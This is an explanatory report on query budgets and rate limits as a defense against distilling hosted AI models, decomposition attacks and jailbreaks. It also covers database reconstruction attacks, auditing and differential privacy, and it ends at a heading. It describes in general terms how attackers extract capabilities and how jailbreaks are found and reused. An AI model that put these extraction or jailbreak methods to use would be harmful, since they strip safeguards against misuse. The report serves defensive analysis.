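# Query budgets as a defense against extracting dangerous capabilities from hosted models

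## Hosted models and what a query budget is meant to protect

Companies that offer AI models over the internet limit how much each customer may use them, mostly to share out computing power and control costs. A query budget is a similar limit meant to keep anyone from asking enough to extract a model's dangerous abilities or the dangerous information it contains. It caps the total that one user or group may ask of the model, counted in questions, text or some measure of how much the answers reveal. When the user or group reaches the cap, the company cuts off or degrades access.

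Suppose a provider hosts a model that could help someone attack a power company's computers, and it limits each customer to 100 questions a day. That limit would also cap how much dangerous capability people could extract from the model if each answer gave away a small, known amount and the provider knew who was collecting the answers. Neither condition obviously holds. A customer who uses the full allowance asks 36,500 questions a year. That might be restrictive for someone trying to copy the model's programming skill, but getting a single fact takes only one question if the model answers it.

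### What a user sees

A hosted model is an AI model that users can reach only by sending requests to its provider. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model privately and query it as often as they like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines open-weight models as models whose weights the public can download. A query budget therefore cannot limit the use of open-weight models, only of models whose weights have stayed with the provider.

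A query is one request and its answer. Providers measure the length of both in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models, so a page of 3,000 characters is roughly 860 tokens.

Users see only part of what the model writes. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and providers usually hide it or show a summary. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage record in which the model generated 1,186 tokens. The customer paid for all of them but could not read the 1,024 reasoning tokens, which left about one token in seven visible. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar rule. No setting returns the raw trace, and the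 customer gets either a summary written by a different model or nothing. On several of Anthropic's newest models, a request that tries to draw the reasoning out into the ordinary answer may be refused.

Some services return extra detail, such as the probability the model gave to each token. These probabilities show how close the model came to choosing other tokens, which the text alone doesn't reveal. Two customers who send the same number of queries can therefore get very different amounts of information, depending on what the provider returns.

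### Three things to extract

An outsider may want to transfer some of a hosted model's abilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software, to another model. Using the hosted model's answers to do this is called capability extraction. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, calls the source model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. In the adversarial case, an outsider sends the teacher many prompts, stores the answers, and trains a student on the prompts and answers, usually against the provider's terms of use.

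According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs the outsider collects and partly on the computing power available to train on them. A cap on queries looks promising because it limits the number of outputs. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide, describes attackers collecting thousands of input-output pairs where there are no rate limits. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, which explains a change the company made to protect reasoning traces, raises the safety concern that copied systems gain new capabilities but lack the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The individual prompts don't have to look dangerous, since a distiller would send hard mathematics problems and ordinary programming tasks.

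Other users want hazardous knowledge, meaning information that materially helps someone cause serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. This involves no second model, because a person reads the answer and acts on it. If the model complies, one query is enough. If it refuses, the user may try a decomposition attack, which splits the forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and combines the answers. Even thirty parts would fit within a daily allowance of 100 queries. A cap low enough to prevent this would also make the model useless to ordinary customers, who may well ask thirty questions in a morning.

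The remaining target is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Almost all the effort goes into finding that input. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) ran automated attacks on seven language models, covering jailbreaks and two related attacks: recovering a developer's hidden instructions and recovering text that a model had supposedly forgotten. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the full reasoning trace was visible. With a budget of 100 queries a day, an attacker would need about ten days with only the answer text, but less than a day with the full reasoning trace.

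Those figures need careful interpretation because the experiments counted a jailbreak as successful when an automated filter flagged the reply as harmful. That is easier to achieve than a correct and usable answer to a hazardous question. The pattern still matters for budgets because jailbreaks can be reused. A person who uses a thousand queries to find one that works on many questions can share it. The next user may then need only one query, so capping the first person's queries does not restrict later users.

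### Budget, rate limit and audit

A customer who sends 100 queries a day uses up a total budget of 1,000 on the tenth day and can send no more. A rate limit caps queries or tokens per unit of time, so it controls how fast the customer can send queries but not how many they send in total. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, the same customer could send 36,500 in a year and 73,000 in two. One person with ten accounts could send 365,000 in a year.

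Nearly all the limits that large providers publish refill over time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that replenishes continuously up to a maximum. A customer on the lowest standard tier may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 400,000 output tokens each minute. Each standard tier also has a monthly spending cap, of $500, $1,000 or $200,000. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner.

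For a small customer, the spending cap is a tighter limit than the rate limit. Generating the full 400,000 tokens a minute would produce about 17 billion tokens in a thirty-day month, and $500 would cover that only at a price below three cents per million tokens, far less than frontier models cost. The cap therefore works like a query budget within a month, but over longer periods it works like a slow rate limit, allowing $6,000 of use a year. The largest customers negotiate their own terms and have no monthly cap.

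OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar scheme, with monthly limits ranging from $100 for free users to $200,000 for any organisation that has bought a total of $500 of credit. Both companies apply their limits to an organisation, which may contain one person or thousands. Neither lists a lifetime cap among its standard limits, so a query budget in the strict sense, one that never refills, is more a proposal than a current practice at these companies.

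OpenAI says its existing limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage load. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, which has little to do with extraction. Most of Anthropic's per-minute input limits exclude text that a customer sends repeatedly and the system has stored, because it takes little computation to process again. Customers are billed for hidden reasoning, although they cannot read it. These are sensible ways to ration computing resources, but poor measures of what a customer has learned.

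In query auditing, the provider examines the history of queries as well as the present one before deciding whether to answer or whether to act against a user. If a student asks 100 unrelated chemistry questions and another customer asks 100 questions that each cover one step of the same dangerous procedure, a limit on quantity treats them alike, but an auditor might tell them apart. Anthropic says its existing defenses include classifiers that try to recognise distillation. Limits and audits can also work together. OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their own users, and to consider either a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Under manual review, the limit only determines whose history a person will read.

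### Measuring what an answer gives away

A budget that tracks danger would have to count something closer to information than to tokens. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, uses a game in which one player picks a whole number from 0 to 63 and the other can find it with six yes-or-no questions. A good first question is whether the number is above 31. Either answer leaves 32 candidates, the next question leaves 16, and the sixth leaves one. Each answer carries one bit, the information in a yes or no when both were equally likely beforehand.

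The uncertainty at the start of the game is its entropy, here six bits. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. DeDeo (2017), in *Information Theory for Intelligent People*, has a father who thinks of a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. The best opening question is whether it is a car. Half the time that ends the game, and otherwise one more question settles it, so the average is 1.5 questions. The general formula is

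H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For the father it gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, which is 1.5 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If T is what the asker wants to know and Z is the answer the asker sees, then

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where H(T|Z) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, after the asker has seen Z. In the number game, "Is it above 31?" yields one bit. "Is it 42?" yields only about 0.12 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. Suppose next that the player who picked the number lies at random a quarter of the time. The best possible question now yields about 0.19 bits, and the guesser needs at least 32 questions on average where six used to do. Nothing about the secret has changed.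 The answers just give away less, and so the same secret takes more queries to extract.

For a hosted model, leakage is how much an answer changes what the asker can infer about the protected information. Kaneko and Baldwin measure it as the mutual information between what the provider displays and what the attacker is trying to find out, so the figure always depends on that target. In their jailbreak experiments, the target is whether the attack succeeds, a yes or no with at most one bit of entropy. Leakage of an ability is much harder to measure this way because nobody has a list of the possible abilities and their probabilities.

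How much an answer leaks also depends on what the asker already knows. DeDeo points out that the uncertainty in the game belongs to the player who is guessing, because the other player already knows the answer. A guesser who has learned that the number is below 8 needs three bits instead of six. Similarly, an answer that tells a trained virologist nothing new might give a novice the information they were missing, and an answer that means nothing to the novice might give the virologist the last detail they needed. The provider can read the queries but generally can't tell what the asker already knew.

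### Three views

People hold roughly three views of these limits. Some think a provider can meter leakage by estimating how many bits each query reveals, working out how many queries an attacker would need, and setting the cap below that number. Kaneko and Baldwin offer a formula of this kind, and there is a precedent in research on private databases, where mathematicians can calculate how many statistical answers are enough to reconstruct the records. Others think the comparison with databases fails because a database has a fixed list of records to protect, whereas a model can produce an open-ended range of answers, and nobody can list in advance which combinations are dangerous. A third group expects no guarantee and values limits for the cost and delay they impose. RAND rates model extraction as relatively easy without safeguards such as access controls and query limits, which suggests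 that limits help but not that they are sufficient. Anthropic says distillers already use thousands of fake accounts, and for them a cap on each account is mainly an added expense. Whether that expense is enough to deter an attacker may depend on whether the attacker is a company copying a programming assistant or a lone person looking for one recipe.

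## How many answers reconstruct a private database

Suppose a hospital holds one secret bit for each of n patients, 1 for those who have a certain disease and 0 for the rest. Researchers can't see the records, but they can choose any subset of the patients and ask how many have the disease. The true answer is the number of ones in that subset. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, used a database of this kind to work out how much such answers give away. Their attacker knows which record belongs to whom and lacks only the bits. Recovering most of the bits from the answers is called a reconstruction attack.

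### Exact answers

Finding out which of n patients have a disease takes n queries if each query covers one patient, but fewer if each query counts the ill patients in one of several overlapping groups. For four patients, three counts are enough: one over patients 1, 2 and 4, one over 1, 3 and 4, and one over 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the answers are 2, 3 and 2. Patient 4 is in all three groups and everyone else is in exactly two, so the sum of the answers is odd only if patient 4 is ill. The sum is 7, so patient 4 is ill. Subtracting patient 4 from each count leaves 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. That total counts each of the other patients twice, so two of them are ill. The first group includes only one of those two, so patient 3, who isn't in it, is ill. The second group includes both, so patient 1 is ill and patient 2 is healthy.

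The same steps work for any set of answers, so three counts can distinguish all 16 possible databases, but two cannot. An exhaustive search in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) gives a minimum of three counts for four records and four counts for five records.

Mathematicians have studied this since the 1960s as the coin-weighing problem. In the version that Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, describes, some of n coins are counterfeit and lighter than the rest. Weighing a group on an accurate scale reveals how many counterfeits it contains, and the task is to identify them all with as few weighings as possible, chosen in advance. Entropy gives a lower limit. A count over at most n records can take at most n + 1 values, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. The database holds n bits if every combination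 is equally likely. The number of queries m must therefore satisfy

m ≥ n / log₂(n + 1)

A count carries only about half that many bits. In a random database, the number of ones in a large group is nearly always within a few multiples of √n of its average, so most possible values hardly ever occur. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi used this fact in 1963 to raise the minimum to about 2n / log₂ n. Bernt Lindström, and independently David Cantor and W. H. Mills, then found sets of queries that achieve this minimum. For large databases, about 2n / log₂ n exact counts are therefore necessary and sufficient.

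One of Lindström's constructions identifies 5,120 records with 1,023 counts, or about five records per query. For a database of that size, the simple limit above is 416 counts, and Kjos-Hanssen's explicit bound is 762. The number of records identified per query grows slowly with the size of the database. For about 10.5 million records, the same construction needs about 1.05 million counts, or ten records per query.

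These figures are for reconstructing the whole database. If answers are exact, even a budget of two queries fails to protect an individual patient. An attacker can query a group containing only that patient or, if the hospital refuses small groups, query two large groups that differ only by that patient. The difference between the two counts is the patient's bit.

### Noisy answers

The hospital can add a random error to each answer. Dinur and Nissim gave two attacks that limit how small this error can be.

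In the first, the attacker has unlimited computing power and asks about every possible subset of patients. Suppose no answer is off by more than E. The attacker goes through all possible databases and keeps any that fits every answer to within E. The true database is kept, and any other database that is kept must be close to it. Among the patients such a database wrongly marks as ill, the true count is zero, so the hospital's answer for that group was at most E. The database can fit that answer only if the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to the patients it wrongly marks as healthy, so it is wrong about at most 4E patients in total. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 900 right.

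To stop this attack, the error in the answers has to grow in proportion to the size of the database, which would ruin most statistics. But the attack requires a query for every subset of the records, and 1,000 patients have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so nobody could carry it out.

The second attack is practical. It uses on the order of n log² n queries, each over a random subset that includes every record with probability one half, and it works when the error is well below √n. The attacker gives each record i an unknown xᵢ between 0 and 1. For each query q with answer a, the attacker requires that

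a − E ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ a + E

where the sum runs over the records in q. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with many linear constraints, finds values that satisfy all of these at once. The attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1. Searching directly over zeros and ones could take exponentially long, but allowing fractions makes the problem manageable for an ordinary computer.

The linear program works because a candidate database with many mistakes is very unlikely to fit the answers for many random subsets. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, the hospital's answers are off by at most 5, and a candidate is wrong about 2,000 patients. A random subset contains about half of those mistakes. Some raise the candidate's count by one and others lower it, and they rarely cancel exactly. The candidate's count typically misses the true one by about 22, half the square root of 2,000, or by more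 if most of the mistakes go the same way. It can fit the hospital's answer only if it misses by 10 or less, which happens for at most about 36% of random subsets. The chance that it fits the answers for 7,000 random subsets is below 1 in 10³⁰⁹⁰. Since there are only about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible databases, almost certainly none with 2,000 or more mistakes fits all the answers. The full proof uses more queries because it also has to exclude candidates with fractional entries, which are far more numerous.

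The attack would fail if the errors could reach 100 (√n in this example). In a database where half the patients are ill, even a candidate with every bit reversed would then fit nearly all the answers.

### The original argument for a query budget

Dinur and Nissim also proved a positive result, which is the original argument for a query budget. If the total number of queries stays well below n, the operator can protect the records with noise of about the square root of the number of queries. This noise can be smaller than √n, so the answers remain useful.

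*Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (Dwork and Nissim, 2004) extended the result to databases that record many facts about each person. Under its definition of privacy, the answers must barely change an attacker's estimate of the probability p that an unknown bit is 1, even if the attacker already knows every other record. Dwork and Nissim measure this change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

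One patient's bit changes a count by at most 1, so if the noise has typical size s, a single answer shifts the attacker's log-odds by roughly 1/s. The noise makes some shifts positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and T answers shift the log-odds by about √T / s instead of T / s. The log-odds also drift slowly towards the truth, but this drift is small as long as √T / s is small. The operator can hold the total shift steady by making s proportional to √T.

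Suppose the hospital has a million patients, allows 10,000 queries and adds noise of about 1,000 to each answer. The total shift is about 0.1. Even an attacker who has every other record, and who initially thinks a patient has a 38% chance of being ill, would end up with an estimate of about 40%. A researcher who counts 500,000 cases gets an answer that is off by about 0.2%. If the hospital answered a million queries with the same noise, the shift would be around 1, enough to raise the attacker's estimate from 38% to more than 60%.

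This calculation shows how the protection scales, but the proven guarantee is much more conservative. The noise in Dwork and Nissim's proof includes logarithmic factors that would multiply it by more than a thousand in this example, making it larger than the counts. These factors stop mattering for large enough databases because √n grows faster than any power of log n.

Answering about n queries safely requires noise of about √n. If the noise is well below √n, slightly more than n queries are enough for reconstruction. A safe query budget therefore depends on the noise level, and doubling the number of queries requires about 1.4 times as much noise.

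### Unreliable answers and cheaper attacks

*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) shows that an attacker can reconstruct a database even if up to 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the rest have errors well below √n. An operator therefore can't protect the database by answering most queries accurately and a few wildly wrongly. The attacker asks for weighted sums of the records, with random weights drawn from a bell curve, and finds the database that minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. The attack needs a number of queries proportional to n.

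A wrong candidate can fit the answers better than the true database only if its mismatch on the corrupted answers outweighs its mismatch on all the others. The threshold is 23.9% because, among values drawn from a bell curve, the largest 23.9% (ignoring sign) make up half of the total size. Someone who corrupts a larger share, and picks which answers to corrupt after seeing the queries, can make the attack return any false database. If they pick without regard to the queries, the attack tolerates almost half the answers being wrong. If the large errors are random and equally likely to go either way, the attack can work even when almost all the answers are wrong.

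*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) reduced the number of queries to n, all fixed in advance. One query covers all the records, and each of the others covers a particular half, chosen so that a simple transform turns the n answers into n estimates, one per record. Each estimate draws on all the answers, so their errors largely average out. By their argument, if no answer is off by more than E, at most 36E² records come out wrong, however large the database is. For about a million records and errors of up to 50, that is at most 90,000 wrong records, or less than 9%.

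They also found an attack on one record at a time that needs the same number of queries however large the database is. It works even if almost half the answers are wildly wrong. If 60% of the answers are accurate to within 5, about 2,000 queries recover a chosen bit with a probability of at least three quarters, and repeating the attack raises that probability. A cap of 10,000 queries on a database of a million records therefore wouldn't prevent it. But the attack needs weighted sums in which some records count up to about 2,000 times as much as others, so an operator can rule it out by allowing only plain counts. It doesn't contradict the square-root rule, which applies to queries in which one person can change the answer by at most 1.

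Even very unreliable answers can harm privacy. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with 100 million records, answers that come within 1 of the truth on just 3% of random queries are enough to break differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that no one person's record changes the probability of any output by much. Breaking it is a lesser breach than reconstruction, but the earlier attacks don't work at such low accuracy.

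All these attackers choose their own subsets or weights, but Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012) showed in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* that common published tables can also allow reconstruction. Suppose the attacker knows the ordinary attributes of 10,000 people, such as age group and postcode, and wants one sensitive bit about each. If an agency publishes accurate counts that relate the sensitive bit to every pair of ordinary attributes, then roughly 100 attributes, or 4,950 pairs, are enough for reconstruction, ignoring logarithmic factors. They extended the method to regression results. An operator who tracks only direct questions about subsets would miss this leakage.

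### The attack on Diffix

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) attacked Diffix, a commercial system that sat between analysts and a sensitive database. Diffix allowed unlimited queries and added a small random error to each count. Aircloak, the company that sold it, reported that the French data protection authority had judged that Diffix provided sufficient anonymity under EU law. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks and gave researchers access to real datasets through Diffix.

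Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. To reduce the number of queries, they started with a range of client numbers that contained 73 loans. Diffix added more noise for each condition in a query, so listing a random subset client by client would have made the answer too noisy to use. Instead, they used a short arithmetic rule on the client numbers to pick out subsets that were random enough.

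An attack on Diffix used 3,500 queries, and Diffix added errors with a standard deviation of 4 to its answers. Linear programming then recovered the status of all 73 loans in one range without a mistake. The same attack also made no mistakes on three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans. Across the four ranges, it used between 25 and 48 queries per record.

The square-root rule suggests that Diffix needed far more noise to be safe. With noise of 4, about 16 queries shift the log-odds on a record by around 1. To keep the total shift the same over 3,500 queries, the noise would have to be about 59. An analyst might accept that much noise in a count over thousands of loans, but it would make a count over a group of 73 useless.

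Cohen and Nissim also ran simulations, averaging ten runs at each setting, to measure how the attack's accuracy depends on the number of queries and the noise. For 100 records and noise with a standard deviation of 4, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. When they held the number of queries at 2,550 and raised the noise, accuracy fell below 99% at a standard deviation of 5 and below 95% at 7. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop. Accuracy changed gradually over this range, so a cap of 1,000 queries would have made the reconstruction somewhat less accurate but would not have kept the records private.

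In another simulation, the researchers dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the client numbers. They took a range of 100 possible numbers, 12 of which belonged to real clients, and simulated 3,500 queries. The attack found 11 of the 12 and wrongly included none of the other 88. The researchers had used exact counts to pick a suitable range, though they believed an attacker could find one by querying Diffix.

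Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness. The fix restricted the kinds of query analysts could write, and Cohen and Nissim had not examined it when they published.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to a fixed secret of n bits, where the attacker knows n and every answer depends on the same bits. Without such a secret, there is no n to compare the number of queries with, and whether a language model contains anything similar is disputed. Even a database can't always be recovered completely, because a given set of statistics may fit many different databases, as Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* Dwork and Nissim's guarantee also requires the records to be statistically independent, so that one person's bit gives no clue to another's.

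The operator must also know what kinds of queries people can ask, because the noise calculation depends on how much one record can change an answer. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, but it can change a weighted sum by 2,000, and a free-form answer may have no such limit.

The attacks assume that the errors stay within a known size, at least for most answers, but this matters less in practice than the proofs suggest. Diffix drew its errors from a bell curve, which has no maximum. Cohen and Nissim also simulated Dinur and Nissim's original method, with an assumed maximum of three standard deviations. In all 240 trials, each with at least 2,550 queries, the program found a database that fitted, although a few answers in each trial should have exceeded the limit.

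The budget covers all the answers one attacker can collect, from any number of accounts. If ten researchers at the hospital each use a budget of 10,000 queries and pool their answers, the shift in log-odds grows from about 0.1 to 0.32, and the 38% estimate can move to about 46%. Dwork and Nissim wrote that the operator must enforce the query limit to preserve privacy, but added: "How this bound is enforced is beyond the scope of this work."

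## How databases limit what repeated queries reveal

Operators of statistical databases tried to stop people from combining answers long before Dinur and Nissim worked out how many answers are enough to reconstruct the records. Early operators commonly refused any query about too few people. If a hospital reports only on groups of ten or more, for example, nobody can ask about a single patient. Many designers thought this rule was enough protection.

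### Subtracting one total from another

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that limiting the size of the groups users can query almost always fails to protect individuals' data. In their example, an imaginary college has 12 employees, and Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The database gives the total salary of any group a user describes, as long as the group has between 2 and 10 members. Without the upper limit, a user could find Dodd's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for all 12 employees.

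The user can't ask about Dodd alone, but can ask for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and of the four women who aren't computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both groups are large enough for the database to answer, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary. Denning and colleagues call the description of the smaller group a tracker, because it helps the user track down one person.

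That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone. It can be any group, provided that the group and the rest of the database each have at least twice the minimum number of members. The seven men in the college qualify. They earn $104,000 in total and the women earn $90,000, so the whole college earns $194,000. The user then asks for the total for the men plus Dodd, which is $119,000, and the total for the women plus Dodd, which is still $90,000 because she is one of the women. These two totals add up to $209,000 and count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting $194,000 leaves Dodd's $15,000.

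A stricter minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. If the database answers only queries about groups of four to eight people, a user can still learn that the four mathematicians gave $900 to political campaigns and that the same four plus Dodd gave $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size could make a database useless for statistics without protecting the people in it.

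Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Jan Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find a tracker within 1,024 queries, one for each subset of the ten. General trackers can be even easier to find. Schlörer calculated that often more than 99% of the possible groups will work as general trackers if the values in each category are equally common.

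### Keeping a history

Neither total in the first example reveals Dodd's record on its own, so the operator has to look at both. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) observed that the access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Query auditing adds that history and refuses a new query if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would determine someone's record. After giving the total for the five women, the database would refuse to give the total for the four.

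It can be hard to see what a set of answers reveals. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example that can be applied to four patients, W, X, Y and Z. The hospital has said that exactly one of W, X and Y is ill, exactly one of Y and Z is ill, and exactly one of X and Z is ill. If Z were healthy, X and Y would both be ill, which contradicts the first answer. So Z is ill, X and Y are healthy, and W is ill, which means the three answers reveal all four records. If each record could hold any number, instead of only ill or healthy, the same three totals would not determine any of them.

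Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that auditing yes-or-no data is hard in general. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, state the problem formally. Each person i has an unknown value xᵢ, either 0 or 1, and each answered query j gives an equation

Σ xᵢ = bⱼ

where the sum runs over the people in group Sⱼ. The auditor must decide whether anyone's xᵢ is the same in every solution. This problem is coNP-complete, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe there is none.

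Jonsson and Krokhin explain the difficulty by starting from one of those problems, which is to decide, given a long list of groups of three patients, whether exactly one patient in each group can be ill. They then add a patient who belongs to none of the groups and ask an auditor whether the answers determine that patient's status. If some combination of ill and healthy patients fits the list, the extra patient could be either, so the auditor should say no. If no combination fits, the auditor should say yes, because their definition counts every patient's status as determined in that case. A fast auditor would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

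This result is about the worst case, and an auditor may handle many real histories quickly. An auditor can also use a simpler test that refuses some safe queries. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan found one such test, which checks whether every ill patient has a healthy counterpart who belongs to exactly the same queried groups. If so, swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which of them is ill. The auditor has to look at the true records to apply this test, which creates another problem.

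### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a user has already learned from a database that three colleagues earn $150,000 in total, and now asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the answer is $70,000, the database can safely return it, because any of the three could earn that much. But if the answer is $50,000, all three must earn exactly $50,000. The database refuses the query only in that case, so the user can infer all three salaries from the refusal.

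With yes-or-no data, a user can exploit this systematically. Suppose an auditor refuses any count that would determine a patient's status, and the user asks how many of patients 1 and 2 are ill. An answer of 0 or 2 would reveal both patients' statuses, so the auditor refuses if they are the same and answers "one" if they differ. Either way, the user learns whether they match. The user then asks about patients 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 999 such queries narrow the possibilities to two databases, with every patient who is ill in one healthy in the other, and vice versa. If the user knows that most patients are healthy, only one of these databases is plausible.

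In the doctoral thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi reports that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. In 2005 Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the past queries, the past answers and the new query, not the true answer to the new query. The user has the same information and could work out the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing.

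In the salary example, the total is $150,000, so a highest salary of $50,000 would reveal everyone's salary. A simulatable auditor therefore refuses to give the highest salary whatever it is, even if it is a harmless $70,000. With yes-or-no data, any count could be zero, which would reveal that everyone in the group is healthy, so an auditor that refuses whenever a possible answer would determine a record must refuse every count, including the first. Kenthapadi also introduced a probabilistic definition of partial compromise to get around the limitations of the all-or-nothing definition.

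*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that calculates everything each refusal reveals and accounts for it when judging later queries. This requires solving a series of optimization problems, and the database still answers some queries exactly and refuses others.

### Answering with measured noise

The alternative is to add a little noise to every answer. Dinur and Nissim had already shown how much noise it takes to prevent reconstruction. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues developed this approach in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of work from 2006. They matched the noise to how much one person's record can change the answer. The 2006 work also introduced differential privacy.

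Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the formal definition. A randomized method M of producing answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. The parameter δ, usually tiny, allows for a small chance that the change is larger. When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. An attacker who knows every other record and initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being ill could raise that estimate to at most 52.5% after seeing the output.

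For a count, the operator can achieve this by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The average size of the error is 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. Comparing counts for two groups that differ by one patient no longer exposes that patient, because errors of around 10 hide a true difference of 0 or 1. The database also never refuses a query because of what the records contain, so its refusals don't leak information about them. The guarantee holds no matter what an analyst later does with the answers.

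An analyst who asks the same question many times can still average away fresh noise, so the operator has to add up the losses. Under basic composition, the values of ε simply add, and k answers cost kε. Advanced composition gives a smaller total when there are many answers and ε is small. If each answer has δ equal to zero, the total loss is at most

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂))

except with a small probability related to δ̂, which the operator chooses. When ε is small, the first term is roughly ε²k and the second term dominates until k becomes very large. The bound therefore grows roughly as √k, for the same reason as in Dwork and Nissim's earlier result.

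For 10,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 100. That guarantee is worthless, because it allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number. With δ̂ at one in a million, advanced composition gives a total of about 6.3, which is far better but still weak, since it allows a factor of more than 500.

The saving depends on having many small losses. With these settings, simple addition gives the lower total for fewer than about 28 answers. If ε is 1 for each answer, simple addition gives a total of k, while the first term of this formula alone is 1.7k, so the formula never improves on simple addition.

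### Tracking a budget as it is spent

Advanced composition lets the analyst choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but the analyst must set the number of queries and the ε of each at the start. Few analysts can plan that far ahead. Someone looking for a link between a drug and a side effect might start with noisy counts at a small ε, then move to more accurate counts at a larger ε if a pattern appears.

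Rogers and colleagues designed two tools for analysts who choose their queries as they go. A privacy filter takes a total budget and, after each answer, either lets the analyst continue or halts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it halts before the privacy loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer needs no preset budget. After each answer, it gives an upper limit on the loss so far, and with the same probability all of these limits are correct.

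The simplest filter adds up the values of ε. If the budget is 1 and the analyst's queries have used 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, then 0.3 remains, so the filter blocks a query that would use 0.5. Blocking it reveals nothing new about the records, because the analyst could have done the same sum. Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works for both filters and odometers.

But an operator can't simply put the amounts an analyst has spent into the advanced formula. The formula assumes the analyst follows a plan made in advance, and it allows a small chance that the loss will exceed its bound. An analyst who decides when to stop after seeing the answers may stop at one of the rare moments when the loss is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues therefore built a filter with a somewhat larger bound that grows at the same rate as the advanced formula. *DDUO (2021)*, which presents a system for checking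 differential privacy while a program runs, describes the filter's constants as slightly worse.

An odometer gives a looser bound because its reading must be right whenever the analyst chooses to look. Rogers and colleagues' odometer is worse than the advanced formula by a factor that grows no faster than √(log log n) for a database of n records, and they proved that some such loss is unavoidable. Since √(log log n) is about 1.6 for a million records and 1.7 for a billion, this flexibility loosens the bound only slightly. Giving many accurate answers still uses a lot of the privacy budget.

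### Budgets in use

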